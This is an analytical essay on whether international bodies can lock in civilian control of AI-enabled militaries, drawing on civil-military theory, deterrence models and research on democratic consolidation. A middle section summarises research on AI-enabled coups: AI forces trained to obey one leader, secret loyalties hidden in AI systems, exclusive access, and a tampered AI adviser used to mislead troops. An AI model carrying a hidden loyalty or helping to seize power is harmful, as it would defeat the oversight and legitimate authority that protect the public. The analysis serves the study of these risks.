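# Can international bodies lock in civilian control of AI-enabled militaries?

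## What is civilian control of the military, and what would it take to entrench it from outside?

Civilian control of the military means that civilians, not officers, have the final say over how a country organises, funds and uses its armed forces. Democracies depend on it, since an elected government that the army can overrule does not really govern. Laws and institutions protect it, as does the fact that anyone who wanted to turn an army against the constitution has, until now, needed a great many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Armed forces increasingly use AI for targeting, planning, logistics, cyber operations and directing weapons. Some researchers fear that a few people in command of an AI-enabled military could act without that cooperation.

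Governments already try to secure civilian control of one another's militaries. NATO, the Western military alliance, made it a prerequisite for joining, as the historian Kohn (1997) noted when formerly communist countries were applying. Whether such outside pressure could still work on an AI-enabled military depends first on what civilian control means, and scholars have defined it in several ways.

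### Who decides, and who checks

An army has to be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask of it and obedient enough to do only what they authorise. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when and why to use force, officers plan and run the operations, and neither side interferes with the other. He argued that officers who have their own sphere become experts in it and lose interest in politics. A professional officer corps, he wrote, will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state" (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*).

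The scheme needs a clear line between military and political questions, and often there isn't one. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, describes the Obama administration's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Senior commanders disobeyed no order, but they pressed for a large troop commitment, played down the political obstacles and sought support in Congress and the press, so much that people thought they were leaving the president little choice.

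Peter Feaver's theory accounts better for such behaviour. *Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2005) treats civilians as a principal, the party that delegates a task, and the military as the agent that carries it out. Officers decide whether to obey by weighing how likely civilians are to catch and punish misbehaviour. When monitoring takes more money or attention, civilians do less of it, and officers are more likely to get away with misbehaviour. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which sets out the theory, counts foot-dragging and hostile leaks to the press as "shirking", alongside plain disobedience. This theory is the more useful of the two for the question of outside influence, because outsiders might be able to change how likely detection and punishment are, while it is much less obvious how they would change an officer corps' professional ethos.

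In *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (2016), the political scientist David Kuehn divides civilian control into authority and oversight. Authority means that civilians can decide every political matter themselves, and can delegate decisions to the military and take them back. It requires laws that let civilians legislate on defence and declare war, and a defence ministry that civilians actually run. Oversight means that civilians can monitor and direct what the military does with the decisions delegated to it. It requires legislative committees, auditors and courts with the power to investigate the armed forces and punish misconduct. The military must also have no reserved privileges that put it beyond these bodies' reach.

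*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes democratic control as nested delegation, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Accountable civilian control needs both links, so that the civilians who command the army themselves answer to a legislature, courts and voters. The US Constitution builds this in by making the president commander in chief and giving Congress the power to declare war, raise forces and make rules for them. However, Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that by the twentieth century the Constitution obstructed civilian control, although the Framers had meant to provide for it. An army that answers to two authorities can appeal to one against the other, but an army that answers to only one is no more accountable than that authority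 is.

The United States in 2025 shows how much civilian control of the military can differ from democratic control. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) lists the senior officers President Trump dismissed after his second inauguration, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and concludes that civilians are "most assuredly" controlling the military. Yet she also thinks American democracy faces unprecedented authoritarian threats, and doubts that the usual civil-military framework can adequately describe them.

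Control also varies with the subject of the decision. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, proposed five dimensions of control, and Kuehn and Aurel Croissant later used five decision areas to score 66 democracies of the "third wave" of 1974–2010 in *Routes to Reform* (2023):

- elite recruitment: whether officers hold political office or decide who does;
- public policy: how much say the military has outside security and defence;
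- internal security: whether the military takes part in, or controls, operations at home;
- national defence: whether civilians devise and decide defence policy;
- military organisation: whether civilians decide doctrine, education, procurement and promotions.

New democracies have mostly done well on recruitment and public policy, but progress in the other three areas has been slower or absent. Decisions about which AI systems an army buys, how it trains people to use them and what doctrine governs them fall largely under one of those three, military organisation, where many civilians had weak control even before military AI.

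Any such score may mislead because, as Sharan Grewal points out in a 2024 review of *Routes to Reform*, an army that obeys may agree with the order, or civilians may have given up asking for what it would refuse. The real test is whether the army obeys orders it dislikes, and an outside inspector would find that as hard to observe as a scholar does.

### Three ways to lose it

A coup is the familiar way to lose civilian control. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Civilians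 can attempt coups too. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the military.

In an executive takeover, by contrast, an elected leader uses the powers of the state to escape legal limits and stay in office. People often call a sudden takeover a self-coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events of this type from their list of candidate coups because a leader cannot unseat himself. For example, they excluded the case of Khaled el-Azm, who became Syria's premier in 1962 through a vote of confidence, quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. The exclusion makes sense for a dataset, but an international rule with the same definition would also leave out takeovers. These are the more persistent danger because new democracies become safer from coups with time but not from takeovers, according to Svolik's *Which Democracies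 Will Last* (2014).

Civilian control in the plain sense offers little protection against a takeover by the leader, and may even help the leader. Kuehn and Croissant examined the 18 democratic breakdowns in their data and, for takeovers, classed the army as a partner or a bystander. The partner armies tended to be under *more* civilian control than the bystanders, and were more likely to have a role in internal security. With so few cases, this is only a correlation, but Grewal's review suggests a plausible mechanism: an army used to obeying civilians is more likely to obey when one of them orders it to shut down parliament.

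Civilians can also lose control of the military gradually, without anyone being removed from office. The army stays in barracks and elections go ahead, but the legislature slowly stops deciding, or even knowing, what the armed forces buy and do. Kuehn recounts that South Korea's armed forces kept considerable privileges well into the democratic period that followed the 1987 transition, and came under effective control only after a long and often confrontational reform. In his reading, control remained partial in most of the new democracies of Asia, Africa and Latin America, where the military continued to dominate defence policy or held the elected government under its tutelage. Civilians sometimes grant the military this independence themselves. Risa Brooks writes that Trump, in his first term, ceded a remarkable degree of operational autonomy to commanders and approved a significant cut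 in transparency about armed conflicts. This kind of loss has no clear date, which makes it hard to write a rule that it would trigger.

### What outsiders could entrench, and with what

Entrenching an arrangement means that a later government or army either cannot reverse it on its own or would face serious consequences for doing so. Reversal can rarely be made impossible in international politics, since states can leave organisations and ignore rulings, so in practice entrenchment mostly means making the consequences worse.

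New democracies have a particular reason to want an outside commitment. Their leaders have strong incentives to break their promises later, and everybody knows it, so neither officers promised fair treatment nor voters promised restraint have much reason to trust them. Joining a regional organisation might help. The political scientist Jon Pevehouse argued that membership gives both the new regime and its opponents more to lose from anti-democratic behaviour, which deters the opponents and makes the regime's promises easier to believe. Poast and Urpelainen (2015), in *How International Organizations Support Democratization*, accept only part of this argument. They distinguish authoritarian reversal, the collapse of a democracy into dictatorship, from democratic consolidation, the point at which such a collapse has become very unlikely. International organisations can build capacity, coordinate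 expectations and make government more transparent, all of which should help a democracy consolidate slowly. But few of them can use force, and states do not want to give them that power, so they are poorly placed to stop a coup that is already under way.

Consolidation also cannot be observed. Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* distinguishes democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive without being consolidated. If an outside body relaxes its terms after twenty quiet years, the democracy may be consolidated, or it may only have been lucky so far.

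Outsiders have roughly four means at their disposal. They can set conditions, making membership, money or equipment depend on how a country governs its army. They can monitor, and so tell a legislature or the public what the defence ministry would rather keep quiet. They can help build institutions, by training auditors, committee staff and civilian defence officials. And they can control something the army needs, such as spare parts, munitions, chips or access to an AI model, and withhold it. The bodies that might do these things differ a good deal:

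- Universal treaty bodies write rules that any state can join; one example is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.
- Regional organisations, such as the African Union and the European Union, can put pressure on members that break shared political rules.
- Alliances, NATO above all, can set terms for entry and then work with members' armed forces every day.
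- Groups of supplier states coordinate which weapons and technologies they allow their firms to export.
- Groups of companies, in this case makers of AI models and chips, can agree on what they will sell to armed forces and on what terms.

An international body must first choose which kind of civilian control to support. If it backs whoever holds civilian office, then in an executive takeover it will back the person dismantling accountability. Accountable control is the better target, but supporting it requires outsiders to judge a country's courts, elections and legislature, which governments resent far more than being asked who signs the generals' orders.

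### A simple model of deterrence

How large would an outside penalty have to be? The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and estimates nothing about any real country. Suppose that someone is weighing whether to seize power. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of holding power, *L* the loss on failure (prison, exile, death), *S* the penalty that outsiders impose after a success, and *q* the chance that they really impose it. Seizing power pays if

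*p*(*V* − *qS*) > (1 − *p*)*L*.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side the expected loss. Rearranged, the expected penalty deters only if

*qS* > *V* − *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose *V* = 100, *L* = 60 and *p* = 0.5. With no outside penalty, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 30, so the attempt is worthwhile. To deter it, *qS* must exceed 40. If the plotters think sanctions are 80 per cent likely, a penalty a little above 50 is enough. If they put the chance at 25 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 160, which is more than the prize is worth. Outsiders who often fail to carry out their threats therefore have to threaten very large penalties, which people are least inclined to believe.

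The four means affect different variables. Conditions mostly set *S*, and monitoring raises *q*, because outsiders can only punish an attempt they notice. Stronger courts at home raise *L*. If *L* is 80 instead of 60, the outside penalty needed falls from 40 to 20. Unlike the other three, control of supplies can work before the attempt, by lowering *p*. If dependence on foreign parts or software cuts the plotters' chance of success from 50 to 40 per cent, an expected penalty of just over 10 is enough to deter them. Below 37.5 per cent, no outside penalty is needed.

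The model assumes a single plotter who knows the odds, whereas real conspirators must guess both the odds and what the others will do. It also assumes that *S* falls on the people who seized power, but sanctions often fall on the population. An army that takes over the state also inherits its enemies, so *V* may be smaller than it looks. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) formally models when armies stay loyal, and argues that it is a flaw in the standard logic to assume that an army strong enough to protect the state must also threaten it. The inequality does not cover quiet independence, which involves no single gamble that a penalty could deter. For an elected leader who already commands the army lawfully, *p* may start high, and AI could raise it further. This matters most in the example because the required penalty rises quickly with *p*, and is already 60 when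 *p* is 60 per cent.

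## How could AI change who is able to command an army?

A coup plotter's chance of success has always depended mostly on other people, because some must carry out the plan and everyone else with a weapon must at least stay out of the way. If AI systems could do the work of those people, the chance of success in the deterrence model would rise, and outside penalties would have to rise too in order to deter a coup.

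### Why plotters have needed other people

Soldiers have stopped coups before by refusing orders. In April 1961, retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television to forbid soldiers to obey the generals. Many conscripts refused the generals' orders, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, the men who had deposed Gorbachev needed to take the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within a day.

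Yet a coup can have very few active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, mentions that 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Such small groups win because the rest of the army does nothing. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each tries to join whichever side the others will join. A minority can therefore succeed by convincing the majority that the outcome is already settled, even if most of that majority preferred the old government. The same desire to side with fellow soldiers usually protects established democracies. Davidson thinks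 American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with an executive takeover.

The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 13 per cent if the plan needs 100 people (0.98¹⁰⁰) and about 90 per cent if it needs five (0.98⁵). For five people to be as much of an obstacle as 100, each would need about a 33 per cent chance of refusing.

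Real soldiers do not decide independently, and if Singh is right, they watch each other closely. If all hundred always made the same choice, nobody would refuse 98 per cent of the time, the same as if the plan needed only one person. A human army lies somewhere between that extreme and fully independent decisions. A hundred machines running copies of the same AI model and receiving the same orders would probably be much closer to always making the same choice. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore remove much of the protection, even if each machine were as likely to refuse as each soldier.

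### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors for "AI-enabled coups", a term it also applies to executive takeovers. It concedes that all three depend on AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence, and could control robots that do a soldier's physical work. The first two risk factors also require armies or governments to be using such systems widely.

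The first risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, whereas developers could train AI systems to obey one person. Armies might end up with such a force through a series of ordinary decisions, though they would be unlikely to build one deliberately. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander in chief, he must be obeyed. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order.

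Davidson told AXRP that in the United States it might be legal to program such robots to follow the president. The text of the Constitution doesn't provide for a robot army, although he thinks it was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military. But Forethought expects military systems to receive a lot of scrutiny, and points out that a leader who cared about future tyranny might not want to set this precedent for successors.

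The second risk factor is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. A secretly loyal system would pursue that person's or group's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had planned for, while appearing to serve the institution that bought it. A simpler planted flaw would only make a system misbehave on a few rare inputs. Forethought thinks that executives of AI companies are the most likely people to create a secret loyalty. Once AI does most of the research inside a company, few employees would be in a position to notice, and one generation of compromised systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, including systems that later design military equipment. Forethought says that in 2025, models that researchers had trained to deceive were still basic and easy to catch, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent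 system would have been very difficult. This leaves open whether outsiders could detect a more sophisticated one.

The third, exclusive access, does not require the army to use AI. If only a few people can use the most capable systems, they have better strategic advice, better hacking tools and faster weapons research than anyone who might oppose them. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs or a government merger could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Within those companies, executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted access to systems that ordinary staff are not allowed to use. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. This is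 one researcher's judgement, but if it is roughly right, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about "internal deployment", in which a company makes an AI system available only to itself. The report argues that this could allow power to build up undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. It also acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. The report therefore adds a second argument to the reasoning about exclusive access, but no independent evidence that power has built up this way.

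The three factors would put different people in command. A head of state who wants loyal machines can ask for them openly, since he already has lawful authority over the army. A company executive has no such authority and would need secrecy, which Davidson considers much harder technically. If the executive succeeded, the army would obey somebody outside the chain of command, possibly without its officers or the civilians above them knowing. Exclusive access could help either of them, for instance by providing advice on getting loyal systems adopted or hiding a loyalty from auditors.

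### What this does to deterrence

In the deterrence model, these developments mostly raise *p*, the chance that a seizure of power succeeds. Holding power is still worth 100 and failure still costs 60. If *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected outside penalty needed for deterrence rises from 40 to

100 − 60 × (0.2/0.8) = 85.

If the plotters think outsiders are 80 per cent likely to carry out their threat, the penalty itself must rise from just over 50 to just over 106, which is more than the prize is worth. If they put the chance at 25 per cent, it must rise from 160 to 340. Strengthening courts at home also helps much less. Raising the cost of failure from 60 to 80 takes 20 off the required penalty when *p* is 0.5, but only 5 when *p* is 0.8, because plotters who expect to win have little reason to worry about the punishment for losing.

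The two calculations can be combined by assuming that a refusal always stops the plan and nothing else can. The plan that needs a hundred people then succeeds about 13 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to be worth attempting even without an outside penalty. The plan that needs five succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and deterring it takes an expected penalty of about 94. These numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, the required penalty approaches the full value of holding power as *p* approaches 1.

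That value might also grow. Rulers have had to keep their supporters content and worry about strikes. Forethought argues that a ruler with a capable enough AI workforce could replace striking workers, and eventually supporters too, and might hold power indefinitely. In the model, each extra point of value adds a point to the penalty that outsiders must threaten.

### How far armed forces rely on AI in 2026

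AI has spread very quickly through the US armed forces. In December 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a portal giving its personnel access to commercial AI models. The portal passed a million users in two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In May 2026 the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it had about 1.5 million AI users, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. By late September, a senior official had given a still higher figure, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

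The numbers come from officials who are promoting the programme, and they count people who use the tools, which is weak evidence of how much the force depends on them. The department also made the portal mandatory, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Much of the early use was office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes users who liked the portal for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, and others who doubted that it could do much more.

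Some uses go further. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the department's chief AI officer, that the portal has more than 100,000 custom AI agents and that agents in a pilot project do part of the compliance work for approving new software. The pilot replaces some human labour, and that labour matters because people who review software are among those who might notice a problem with it.

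AI is also part of how the military directs operations. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), an official says the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. Michael has said fighting is the department's main focus for AI, ahead of office work and intelligence. In remarks that Smith quotes, he said AI built into military systems should help troops act faster, more accurately and with better judgement, and make them "as lethal as possible".

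Nearly all of this is decision support, in which AI informs or speeds up the work of a person who can still refuse an order. The clearest move towards replacing personnel is the department's effort to scale up autonomous drones, which Smith mentions briefly, but even a large fleet of them would fall far short of the robot army in the scenarios. These reports cover only one country and give no example of a unit in which AI has replaced the people whose refusal could stop an unlawful order.

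Decision support could still matter in a crisis. If soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do, it matters who tells them what the others are doing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers tamper with an AI adviser that most of the force relies on, so that it presents their coup as already accomplished, though every soldier remains free to refuse. An army would be easier to mislead in this way if it got its picture of events from one system instead of the several it used to have.

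### Crews, monitors and rival systems

Armed forces still need human crews, mechanics and suppliers, and aircraft soon become useless if nobody refuels or repairs them. Forethought argues that a plotter would not have to automate the whole military, because a small part of it has often been enough to seize power when the rest stayed passive. It also expects AI to take over physical work eventually. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could one day cost less than $1, but accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

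The first reply is fairly convincing about seizing power but less so about keeping it. A coup may take a day or two, and a walkout by mechanics may not affect the force for weeks. Governing takes much longer and needs many more people. Davidson himself recalls a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society had stopped cooperating. He thinks very powerful AI could replace those people too, but that would require much more automation than seizing a capital. Until such automation exists, a plotter who used AI to take power would still need many people to govern.

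AI could also help civilians control the military. In Feaver's theory, officers can evade civilian control more easily when they are hard to monitor, and AI could make monitoring easier. A legislative committee with few staff could search contracts and spending records that nobody now has time to read. Forethought wants legislatures to build technical capacity for this reason, but warns that monitors may have weaker systems than the people they monitor. The military also uses AI to write reports to its overseers. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials encouraging the use of GenAI.mil for this purpose. Congress might get its reports sooner, but it might learn less from them if nobody checks the text carefully.

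Developers might instead build military AI that refuses unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Forethought favours AI that follows the law, but argues that the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and that a commander could give the system false information or search for a legal argument it accepts.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use equally powerful AI to stop the plotter. Davidson answered that they would lack the authority to do so, because the government decides which software runs on its robots and an opponent could not install a rival AI system on them. This answer works better for a head of state than for a company executive, who would have to get past the military's own security checks. Davidson also accepts that real forces will combine hundreds of different AI systems in complicated ways,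 and that bringing them all under one group's control might prove too hard. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

Rival units might also hold systems from different suppliers. Davidson likes this idea, and suggests that one company's model could control a robot while another's can shut it down. However, he thinks a plotter might succeed with only 10 per cent of the systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Different suppliers would therefore help only if some of their systems actively opposed an unlawful seizure of power. Forethought adds that systems from different makers may share the same weaknesses if one dominant company's AI helped to design them all.

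By the earlier calculation, if a plan needs the cooperation of three independent models, each would have to refuse about 49 per cent of the time for the three to be as much of an obstacle as the hundred soldiers who each refuse 2 per cent of the time. A few suppliers' models can thus replace a large number of people as a check only if each model is much more likely to refuse than a typical soldier. The Pentagon has begun to diversify its chatbots, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that it announced two additional suppliers' models at the end of August. In data analysis, however, it has consolidated, with Maven taking over work that as many as ten separate systems used to do.

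## Do international organisations help new democracies survive?

If fewer people inside an army can stop a seizure of power, it matters more whether anyone outside it can. The best evidence comes from countries that became democracies in the second half of the twentieth century, many of them after military rule, and then joined international organisations. Political scientists have compared these countries with others that had fewer or different memberships. The studies measure whether democracy survived, which is only a rough guide to civilian control, because a democracy can last for decades while its army runs defence policy. But a country that loses its democracy to a coup or to its own president also loses accountable civilian control.

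### What membership offers officers and business owners

Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from the Outside-In* (2002) found that membership of regional organisations was correlated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. His *Democracy from Above* (2005) extended the argument to the survival of democracy and examined the process behind the correlation in Hungary, Peru, Greece, Paraguay, Guatemala and Turkey. He argues that regional organisations change how much business elites, the military and other groups that could wreck democracy stand to gain or lose from it.

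Business owners may fear that an elected government will take their property. *Democratization and International Organizations* (Mansfield and Pevehouse, 2006) gives the example of Spain and Portugal, where economic elites were at first quite hostile to democracy. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, required its members to respect property rights, which gave these elites a guarantee that no national government could offer alone.

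Officers considering a coup have to think about what the country they would then be running could lose. Shortly before Greece joined the European Community, its foreign minister, Constantine Mitsotakis, said that would-be dictators were bound to know that abolishing democracy meant "immediate ostracism from the Community". The Community had suspended Greece's associate membership after officers seized power in 1967, but the dictatorship lasted until 1974. The episode does not prove that ostracism brings down a military government, though a full member would have had more to lose than an associate did.

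Guatemala shows how hard it is to tell how much an international organisation helped. In May 1993 the elected president, Jorge Serrano, suspended the constitution and the legislature. The secretary-general of the Organization of American States (OAS) travelled there to warn Serrano's supporters that the country might be isolated. Serrano was out of office by June, and the military played a key part in removing him. Pevehouse thinks the warning was a major reason, because many junior officers feared isolation. Poast and Urpelainen object that the United States was cutting aid and threatening Guatemala's trade preferences at the same time, so the OAS may be getting credit for the effect of American pressure. Either way, the pressure worked through officers who could refuse to support the president, and a president with military AI that obeyed him would need the support of fewer officers.

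The two kinds of pressure may also be hard to separate in principle. *Regional Integration and Democratic Conditionality* (2015), a book on treaty clauses that make democracy a condition of membership, suggests that regional organisations may be unable to adopt such clauses without powerful members. If so, an organisation's threat comes partly from its strongest member.

### Binding oneself and one's successors

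New democratic leaders struggle to make credible promises, and Mansfield and Pevehouse explain how joining an international organisation can help. The entry conditions are demanding, so meeting them is better evidence of commitment than a speech, and it helps voters, investors and officers tell a sincere reformer from one who plans to stop halfway. A government that later breaks the rules risks bad publicity, lost benefits and possibly expulsion. A coup would bring the same losses, so the commitment also constrains successors and generals who never agreed to it.

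If this is right, countries should join more organisations as they become democratic, and Mansfield and Pevehouse found that they do. Using data for 1965 to 2000, they counted the organisations that each country joined or left each year. Countries that had moved towards democracy in the previous five years gained about 20 per cent more memberships than countries whose type of government had not changed, and nearly 40 per cent more than countries moving towards autocracy. Democratising countries also joined organisations with more democratic members. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average democracy score of these organisations was about two points higher than that of the organisations stable autocracies joined. However, the statistical model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in membership changes, so most of the variation must have other causes.

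The discussion so far concerns why countries join international organisations. Mansfield and Pevehouse offer only what they call a preliminary test of whether joining helps democracy survive. They identified 380 episodes of democratisation, 47 of which were followed by a move back towards autocracy within five years. Countries that avoided such a move belonged to an average of 1.65 organisations with highly democratic memberships, compared with 0.60 for those that did not. For organisations joined during the transition, the averages were 0.59 and 0.09.

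These are large gaps, but the comparison does not control for other factors. Richer countries, for example, might be both more readily admitted to such organisations and less likely to slide back. The number of episodes also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each episode is a five-year window, and the windows appear to overlap, so one country's transition probably counts several times.

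Mansfield and Pevehouse also tested whether joining more organisations of any kind made countries more likely to democratise, and found no significant effect. They see no conflict with Pevehouse's earlier work, because he studied how democratic regional organisations were, while they counted all organisations alike. Together, the results suggest that joining another organisation does little to start a transition unless its other members are democracies.

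### Telling a consolidated democracy from a lucky one

Svolik turned his distinction between consolidated democracies and lucky ones into a statistical method, which Poast and Urpelainen adopted. The method, a split-population model, assumes that consolidated democracies have essentially no risk of reversal and that the rest, treated as transitional, face a risk every year.

In a simplified version, let *π* be the share of democracies that are consolidated, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a transitional democracy lasts *t* years. The share of all democracies still standing after *t* years is then

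*π* + (1 − *π*)*S*(*t*).

Every democracy that collapsed must have been transitional. One that is still standing might be either, and the chance that it is consolidated is

*π* / [*π* + (1 − *π*)*S*(*t*)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of new democracies are consolidated and face no risk of reversal, while the rest are transitional and face a 5 per cent risk each year. About 36 per cent of the transitional ones will last twenty years (0.95²⁰). A democracy that has gone twenty years without a reversal therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of being consolidated, which is rather low if an outside body is thinking of relaxing its terms.

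In the model, outsiders might help either by moving more countries into the consolidated group or by reducing the yearly risk for those that remain transitional. The next table compares these two effects using the same invented numbers.

| | Democracies surviving 20 years | Democracies surviving 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 62% | 43% |
| Help raises the consolidated share from 40% to 50% | 68% | 52% |
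| Help cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 4% | 67% | 45% |

The two kinds of help are almost impossible to tell apart after twenty years, but the difference is clear after sixty, because a transitional democracy with a slightly lower risk of collapse will still probably collapse eventually. Researchers who look only at how long democracies last can therefore mistake one kind of help for the other.

Real estimates are harder to make than the one in this example. The researcher has to let income, past military rule and other factors affect both the chance of consolidation and the risk of reversal, and assume a mathematical shape for how the risk changes over time. Poast and Urpelainen used the Weibull distribution, a common choice, partly because the model produced no answer with the alternative they tried.

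### More consolidation, but no clear protection

Poast and Urpelainen studied 79 countries from 1965 to 2001, excluding long-established democracies, and recorded 34 democratic reversals. A reversal meant that a country no longer had an elected and accountable executive, free and fair elections, or voting rights for most adult men. Both coups and executive takeovers could count. For each country and year, Poast and Urpelainen counted the organisations the country had joined since becoming democratic and subtracted any it had left. They ignored memberships inherited from the dictatorship, reasoning that autocrats may join organisations for different reasons.

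New memberships in international organisations were associated with a higher chance of democratic consolidation. An increase from 25 to 27 memberships was associated with a 10 per cent higher chance in democracies that had replaced a civilian dictatorship (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 12) and a 28 per cent higher chance in those that had replaced a military one (22 to 34). These are relative increases, so a 25 per cent chance of consolidation after military rule would become roughly 32 per cent.

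Before their analysis, Poast and Urpelainen had thought the opposite pattern equally plausible, because membership might be useless while a recently deposed army could still return. In their equation for consolidation, past military rule subtracts 0.90, and each new membership narrows that gap by 0.06. By this estimate, a democracy with a military past would need about 15 new memberships to match one that had a civilian past and the same number of memberships. In three alternative versions of the model, it would need closer to 20. Democracies with a military past averaged 10.

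They attribute the effect to practical and often routine help. In 2008, for example, the OAS began a project to help Panama's electoral tribunal meet an international standard for quality management by writing manuals and reviewing procedures. Of 654 OAS projects between 1992 and 2010, only 31 were meant to prevent political crises. Almost all of these were in Colombia and Haiti, and they responded to crises that had already happened. This is good evidence of how the OAS spends its time, but it doesn't establish that such help consolidated democracy, because the statistical model counts memberships and doesn't measure the help each country received.

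Membership had no clear effect on reversals in the main model, but the result kept changing when Poast and Urpelainen added other factors one at a time. For democracies without a military past, membership had no significant effect when they controlled for economic globalisation, significantly reduced the risk of reversal when they controlled for social globalisation (the spread of people, information and ideas), and significantly increased it when they controlled for earlier reversals. They advise caution about drawing firm conclusions from these results, yet they conclude fairly flatly that membership will not deter coups or revolutions. With only 34 reversals in the data, it would be safer to conclude that the question remains open. The positive effect on consolidation held up in all these versions of the model.

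### The selection problem

Every study of whether international organisations help new democracies survive faces what researchers call the selection problem, because countries do not join organisations at random. Membership will look more helpful than it is if countries with good prospects find it easier to join, and less helpful than it is if countries in trouble are keener to join.

Pevehouse addresses selection mainly through case studies, in which he looks for signs that an organisation actually changed the minds of officers or business owners. This is the most direct approach, but it can leave two explanations possible, as the Guatemalan case showed. Mansfield and Pevehouse mostly studied selection itself, trying to explain which countries join. When they studied how democratic the chosen organisations were, they corrected for the fact that some countries join nothing in a given year,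 but they made no such correction when they compared countries that slid back with those that did not.

Poast and Urpelainen made the most systematic attempt to account for which countries join international organisations. They first estimated how likely each country was to join one in a given year, using its region, regional trends over time and whether it had become democratic in the last five years. They then used this estimate to calculate a correction term for the main model. The term was negatively related to consolidation, which they take to mean that countries join when consolidation looks difficult. If so, simply comparing members with non-members would understate the benefits of membership.

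The correction is valid only if a country's region affects consolidation solely through membership of international organisations, which is doubtful. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006), argue that links with democratic neighbours can themselves strengthen support for reform and help sustain a new democracy's institutions. A country in a democratic region might therefore join many organisations and also consolidate, without membership causing the consolidation.

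Another difficulty is that older democracies tend to have more new memberships. A country's count returns to zero when its democracy collapses, so high counts tend to belong to democracies that have already lasted a long time. Poast and Urpelainen reply that countries join most organisations in the early years, but even if joining slows down, the total usually keeps growing. In their data, democracies with a civilian past had on average about 33 new memberships after 33 years, and those with a military past had about 10 after 11 years. Because the count follows age so closely and older democracies are safer, age may account for some of the apparent effect of memberships. These figures are only group averages, so they do not refute the finding, but they are a good reason not to take the 10 and 28 per cent literally.

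### Slow help and sudden seizures

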